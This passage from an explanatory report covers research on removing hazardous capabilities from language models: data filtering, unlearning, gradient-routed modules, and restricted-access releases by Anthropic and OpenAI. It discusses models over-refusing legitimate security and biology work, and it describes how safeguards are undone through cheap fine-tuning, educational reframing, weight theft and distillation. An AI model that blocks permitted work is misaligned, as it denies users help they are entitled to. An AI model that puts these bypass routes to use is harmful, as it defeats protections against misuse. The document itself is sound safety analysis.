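| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

Guessing scores 25 per cent on both biology tests. The filtered models did little or no better than that when the answer options were presented separately, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were presented together. With the options together, they may have been eliminating unlikely answers rather than using knowledge of biology, which would explain why the lead almost disappeared when the options were separate. General ability hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

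The unfiltered model had little knowledge of this biology, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that would learn a lot of it without filtering.

### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training. It makes the model's internal activity on hazardous text as unrelated as possible to the original activity, while keeping its activity on ordinary text the same. RMU is similar, but it pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a random target.

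Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered biology scores more when the models saw the answer options together, and filtering lowered them more when the models saw each option separately. Filtering held up much better under further training on biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

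The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. General articles are unlikely to have taught a model specialised virology, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking. The filtered models apparently lacked this knowledge.

The test used 305 million tokens, about 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion on which the models had trained. If the documents removed by the strong filter were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many as the test put back. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the removed text was probably harmless, whereas the fine-tuning papers were all on the subject. The experiment shows that filtering makes the capability harder to recover, not that recovery is impossible.

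The computation costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run of this length costs about $50. They think someone with suitable data and skill could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues consider good data the larger expense, noting that the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

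### Information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use hazardous information in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source.

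Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no tested combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. This is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a long technical paper that the user can't follow without help, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

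The researchers also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. They rewrote the WMDP papers to contain errors and mixed them into the final phase of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess.

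### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents loses useful text and also misses short passages in documents about other subjects. A news report about a war may include two sentences on a disease outbreak, and a model can learn from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases.

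Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They trained a classifier to mark medical tokens, then handled those tokens in one of two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In *removal*, they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

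For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. After token removal, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The 7,000-fold figure makes the loss look larger than it was, because each further improvement in prediction takes much more computation than the one before. But other tests confirm that the loss was real. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one responded to a user with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

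A model trained with medical tokens removed can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions, though the result seems to depend on how the training data is filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

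Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that models trained on filtered data were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to block just one of those subjects would have to filter only that one.

### When the labels are wrong

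Filters depend on labels, and nobody can check billions of documents by hand. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly swapping some of its labels. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing anything that looked remotely medical, but this also removes useful text. A large enough model can learn much of the lost material from the remaining text, but the developer has to pay for the larger model.

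Other researchers have tried to make training less sensitive to labelling mistakes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. For each example, ordinary training computes a *gradient*, which is used to change the network's weights to improve its predictions. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example's label.

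Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and apply three rules:

- When a text is clearly about the subject, only the reserved part learns from it.
- When a text is clearly about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
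- When the label is uncertain, the whole network learns in the normal way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Most of what the model learns about the unwanted subject from unlabelled text also ends up in the reserved part, even though this text can change any part of the network. Once labelled examples have made the reserved part good at Spanish, for example, an unlabelled Spanish sentence activates it strongly and changes mainly its weights. Researchers call this effect *absorption*.

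Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a data filter would have let all of it through.

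They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Here the labeling errors were natural, because an article on medicine or chemistry can contain plenty of biology. At the same level of general ability, the model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. Bringing it back to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 92 million.

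The method resisted retraining about as well as a strict filter, without discarding the neighbouring subjects. However, the model needed roughly 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues expect them to be as vulnerable as filtered models to information in the prompt.

### Four modules in one model

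*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), an "off switch" design that applies gradient routing to several subjects at once. The research company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic.

Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a *core* and adds a small module for each dual-use subject. With four modules, the output of the block is

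output = C(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x)

Here x is the input to the block, C is the core, and E₁ to E₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model from one training run. With filtering, each version would need its own run.

When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token, and the other modules are off. The virology module learns from every such text, but the core learns from only a set proportion of them, which was half in the main experiment. Anthropic describes the core's general-purpose weights as frozen during this training, which is true only for the remaining texts. A higher proportion makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core after someone deletes the module.

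The core always learns from general text. In a fifth of cases, the program also switches on one randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module switched on.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. They mostly tested five of the 16 configurations, the core alone and the core with each single module. They also switched on all four modules together, a combination never used in training, and the model's performance in virology held up.

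They report results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of training after which an ordinary model predicts the same text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was 60 per cent of the way through training. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic that both were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65.

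The ratio on a missing subject can still reach 0.6 because much of predicting any text is predicting grammar and common words, which the core has learned. The measure can mislead for the same reason. Roland and colleagues scored their models only on next-token prediction, and a developer can't tell from a ratio of 0.6 in virology whether the model could answer a virologist's question.

On the four realistic subjects, GRAM nearly matched filtering, including in its resistance to fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning test was much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens per subject instead of 305 million. Roland and colleagues say they were modelling a limited adversary, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the capability.

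A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train the core on filtered data and then train a small add-on for each subject. This worked about as well in most of the tests, but performance generally fell when the researchers used several add-ons together.

GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Filtering and the add-on method both let the unlabelled virology and cybersecurity papers through as general text. Each had an average ratio of 0.85 on the subjects the model was supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the difference but have not tested this directly. They also don't know whether later training, such as refusal training, would mix the subjects together again. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

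### Larger models

The evidence so far on whether these methods work on larger models is fairly encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. However, they ran the two largest sizes only once, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which they attribute to their choice of settings.

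Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the trend. A small model improves at virology mainly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model already has good English, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology, and a model trained on filtered data misses that improvement.

A filtered model does not necessarily get worse with size when the gap widens, and the study by Maiwald and colleagues shows why this matters. The study examined protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as other models predict missing words. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of their training sets as a safeguard.

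Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when the model ranks the mutations perfectly. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses.

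Going from the smallest model size to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so filtering slowed the improvement but did not stop it. A developer who cares about what a model can do, rather than how it compares with an equivalent unfiltered model, would have to watch the increase that remains with filtering.

Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every size, and Maiwald and colleagues put the cost for the largest model at under $80. The fine-tuning took at most 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.44 per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried only an eighth of that share, so it is unclear how their models would have fared in a longer test, though proteins and text are different enough that this comparison is only a hint.

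The data makes a bigger difference. Most protein sequences are in public databases, so nobody has to pay experts to write them, and the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues rely on hardly exists. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

The studies had different results on how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that recovering the capability in larger models took fine-tuning data equal to a smaller share of their pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

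All of these models are far smaller than the most capable ones. Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse in larger models, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few texts that a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues found that selective gradient masking leaked less as models grew, but they tested only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

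### Skills that no set of documents contains

Filtering depends on finding the texts that teach a capability, which is easiest when the knowledge is precise and comes from few sources. Maiwald and colleagues found that a 650-million-parameter model's performance on a viral family depended mostly on training with proteins from that family, and that proteins from other families helped little.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies. They tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. A model needs no special facts to be rude, so it can learn to be rude from a few examples.

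Finding flaws in software requires precise knowledge, but ordinary programming texts teach much of it, and a filter for hazardous text would leave those texts in the training data.

GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on cybersecurity, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers. Roland and colleagues did not test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in programs, and it might not have, since the core had learned from code. The Lisp module is no better evidence that this skill can be removed, because a developer can easily recognise a Lisp file but has no comparable way to pick out the files from which a model learns to notice a programmer's mistaken assumption.

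Rathi and Radford acknowledge a general version of this problem. Their classifier looks for words about medicine as a stand-in for words that make a model better at medicine, so it may miss influential text that looks harmless. They suggest that researchers could instead estimate how much each piece of text contributes to a capability and remove the pieces that contribute most. That might catch what a classifier misses when the subject is narrow, but for finding flaws in software, it might well remove a lot of good, ordinary code.

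## Choosing between refusal, removal and restricted access

A developer that can't separate a harmful skill from a useful one still has to decide what to release. Its options include refusal training, filters with exceptions for vetted customers, unlearning, and filtering the training data. These differ in who can undo them, how hard it is to recover the capability, what legitimate users lose, whether the safeguard can respond to context, and whether the developer can reverse the choice later.

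For a closed-weight model, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Who else can undo it | Recovery cost | What legitimate users lose | Responds to context? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users who find a jailbreak | Time and skill, and sometimes less accurate answers | Answers to requests the model wrongly refuses | Partly, from what the user writes | Yes, with another version of the model |
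| Filters, relaxed for vetted customers | Users who evade the filter or misuse a vetted account | Time and skill, or a false identity | Answers the filter wrongly blocks, and advanced work for anyone without approval | Yes, including who is asking | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Unlearning | Users who find a wording that works, or who can fine-tune | Low with fine-tuning, otherwise uncertain | The subject and some neighbouring knowledge | No | Yes, if it kept the original weights |
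| Filtered training data | Users who supply the missing documents | Finding the right documents | The subject and some neighbouring knowledge | No | Only by training further |

The next table covers open-weight models. Its costs are estimates from research on models smaller than today's most capable ones.

| Option | Who can undo it | Recovery cost | What legitimate users lose | Responds to context? |
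|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Anyone who can alter the weights | Under $5 of computation for a model with 70 billion parameters | Little, since they can remove the refusals too | Partly, until someone removes it |
| Filters and vetting | Anyone who downloads the weights | None | Nothing | No |
| Unlearning | Anyone who can fine-tune | A little further training | The subject, until they retrain the model | No |
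| Filtered training data | Anyone with suitable data | Under $100 of computation, plus data that might cost tens of thousands of dollars | The subject, until they retrain the model | No |

The second table leaves out reversibility because it is the same for every option. A developer can loosen any restriction by releasing another version of the model, but it can't tighten one on copies that people already have. A developer that is unsure how dangerous an open-weight model is therefore has a reason to release the more restricted version first.

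The safeguards that respond to context are also the easiest to undo for someone who has the weights, because a system that answers one person and refuses another must still contain the knowledge.

### How many harmless requests a safeguard stops

In a hypothetical example, one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a safeguard stops 95 per cent of malicious requests and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of every 1,000 requests, it stops on average 0.95 malicious ones and about 20 legitimate ones. Only about 4.5 per cent of the stopped requests are malicious, even though the safeguard makes few mistakes, because legitimate requests are so much more common. For half of the stopped requests to be malicious, the safeguard would have to stop fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests.

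The safeguard may still be worth having, since one attack can do far more harm than 20 wrongly stopped requests. But the 2 per cent error rate is an average, and some users may be affected much more than others. Suppose 50 of the 999 legitimate requests are about computer security, and all 20 mistakes fall on those. A security analyst could then expect the safeguard to block 40 per cent of her legitimate requests.

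If the developer removes the knowledge instead, all 50 of those requests get worse answers. Some requests that never mention security may get worse answers too, such as one from a programmer whose code needs to avoid a common flaw. The loss is also harder to notice, because a model that has unlearned a subject may give a wrong answer with no notice to the user, whereas Anthropic tells users when a weaker model has answered in place of Claude Fable 5.

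Removing a capability also affects the malicious requests that a safeguard would miss. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguard, an attacker who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but removal doesn't depend on catching the attacker in time.

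Published averages can mislead in the same way as the 2 per cent figure. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average counts a session on holiday planning the same as one on virology, and Anthropic was sending most biology and chemistry requests to its older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting quickly provoked a backlash from AI researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

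### Should some limits ignore context?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat *capability control* as a separate goal from alignment. They define alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, so what an aligned model should do depends on the situation. An answer that suits a classroom might be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Capability control sets limits that hold in every situation. For example, a model would not explain how to make a human pathogen more lethal, even to a scientist with a good reason to ask.

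Siddiqui and colleagues mainly argue that attackers can exploit a rule that depends on context. A model usually learns the context from what the user writes, and people have got past refusals by presenting harmful requests as educational. Some researchers think a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits because it would handle harmful requests correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that its judgement would still depend on context that an attacker can reframe, so developers need a fixed limit as a backstop.

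Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that combining the two goals hides how much each one harms performance. Safety training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and they conjecture that capability control causes most of this loss. They cite *over-refusal*, in which a model declines harmless requests, as support. The conjecture is hard to test because developers usually train for both goals at once. Even if it is right, opponents of fixed limits could also use it to argue against such limits.

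A fixed limit is possible without removal. Siddiqui and colleagues count refusal training and filters as capability control too, and recommend combining them with control of the training data. Removal enforces a fixed limit automatically, because a model can't give any user knowledge it lacks.

The opposing view is that the harm in dual-use knowledge depends on who asks and why, so refusals and access rules suit it better. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. A company may hire someone to break into its network, and a criminal may do exactly the same things without permission. Examining the exploit could not show whether the network's owner had agreed to it, so a limit that ignored context would have to stop both people or neither. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse takes context into account by prohibiting dual-use activities that users carry out with malicious intent, without authorisation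 or beyond the authorisation they have.

Defenders of fixed limits can rightly object that a claim of permission typed into a chat cannot be trusted, but a developer can check identity and permission outside the chat, where rewording a request makes no difference. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a similar idea for models that use tools. A program tracks where each piece of information came from and applies a strict rule to what the model may do with it, such as whether it may operate a bank account. The rule is fixed, but how it applies depends on context, which is given by labels that someone else supplies. They warn that fully trusted labels can be hard to obtain. Reliable vetting can be hard too, because someone can steal an approved account and an approved employee can misuse one.

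Siddiqui and colleagues accept that absolute limits can conflict with usefulness, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. A fixed limit does little harm where hardly anybody has a legitimate need and one failure could be catastrophic, as in the pathogen example, but it would seriously hinder exploit development, which defenders do every day. The hard cases are specialised methods in fields like virology that a few thousand scientists might need. With so few scientists, vetting each one is at least practical.

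### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's pairing of Fable and Mythos is the fullest example of restricted access so far. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone and gave those partners Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on. Each group would then have safeguards lifted only where its work required it.

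Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had first planned wider access to Mythos for February but delayed it by four months to strengthen protection against misuse, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The delay also kept the model from people who would have used it well.

Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the general version could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. The company expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60 per cent less often per session in its coding tool than they had with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from permitting a task that the old rules blocked, so the figure overstates how much better the filters had become at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

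In biology, the new filters blocked harmless elementary and medical questions 85 per cent less often than the original filters did. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to an older model, so the change helped students and patients much more than it helped working biologists.

With Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks alone doesn't show that they are, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less.

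People who need the restricted abilities apply through one of two programmes, the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic also lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, without joining the cyber programme. This narrower route restricts how customers use the model more than who can use it. It probably suits a company that wants its own code checked and doesn't want to write exploits.

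Vetting customers should lower the share of requests that are malicious, which means more false alarms for each malicious request stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one request in 100,000 from vetted customers is malicious. The safeguard in the earlier example would then stop about 2,100 legitimate requests for every malicious one, compared with 21 among the general public. A developer that trusts its vetting therefore has good reason to relax the filter for these customers. However, the rare malicious request might come from someone skilled enough to have passed the checks, so the developer still has reason to monitor how vetted customers use the model.

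### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI restricts access through a programme called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. A separately trained model for Red customers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 per cent.

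OpenAI says Blue access removed the guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol. This hardly changed the result of OpenAI's own test, which measures whether a model responds to difficult requests, so the model's trained refusals must have been stopping most of those requests. A developer that relies on trained refusal can't serve vetted customers just by switching off a filter, and may need to train and maintain another model for them. The test provides little evidence about ordinary defensive work, which is what Blue is meant for.

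GPT-6 Astra came with tighter limits. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI said a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber functions first, followed by Blue customers. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

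For everyone else, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests if OpenAI judges the account to be higher risk. The company admitted that its extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

By November, OpenAI had not yet extended reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers as planned, but said it was still working on the change. Blue customers had reduced refusals on some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but still had Astra's standard safeguards, and only Red customers had reduced refusals on Astra. That month OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it also rated Critical. Even Red customers need separate approval to use it, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports continuous monitoring and a rule that high-risk tools work only from approved internet addresses.

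Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is strongest if those models are nearly as capable as Astra, because the limits then barely hinder attackers. Even so, defenders can use the same models for tasks Astra refuses.

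### Who gets access

OpenAI checks an individual applicant's identity and requires a paid account with a physical security key. Approval also depends on the intended use and on the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to clients. These checks mostly establish who someone is and what they say they will do, and OpenAI also monitors their activity once they have access.

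Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says a few may get access to Red as an exception. This is hard on independent researchers, whose work may be as advanced as that of a large security company. Judging applicants by their wider usefulness could also favour big organisations over, say, a small hospital with one computer technician. The hospital needs protection at least as much, but would probably have to rely on a supplier that has access.

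Access can also depend on an organisation's nationality. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that when a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos in June, early testers such as Cisco kept their access to the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Later that month the US government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to include others in the US and abroad. At the end of November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find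 and fix hidden*, 2026).

A defender that one company excludes may get help from another. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA among the users of its cyber models, along with NATO and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, and all four now have published fixes. An agency excluded from such models might have found those flaws later or not at all.

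### If the weights leak

Restricted access protects a model only while the developer controls the weights. Nachez notes in *Same model, different safeguards* that Fable 5's safeguards are separate from the weights. A thief who copied the weights from a server running either Fable or Mythos would therefore escape the filters, identity checks and monitoring.

Once a closed-weight model is stolen, it is much like an open-weight one, except that fewer people have it at first. The recovery costs in the second table then apply to it.

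A capability can also spread without the weights leaking, because a competitor can distil the model by training another one on its answers, often collected through thousands of fake accounts. Amodei is more worried about dangerous abilities spreading without their safeguards than about lost business. Anthropic sends requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, and with Fable 5.1 it blocked one well-known distillation technique. The existing filters should also help a little, because a model trained on Fable's answers would see few worked exploits, but it could still learn general programming skill from those answers, and that skill carries over to finding security flaws.

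Deletable modules like those Anthropic helped test might reduce the damage from theft while still giving vetted users access to the full model. The developer could delete the virology module from the copies that serve the public and keep the full version on a few well-guarded machines. A thief would then get the virology capability only by stealing the full version.
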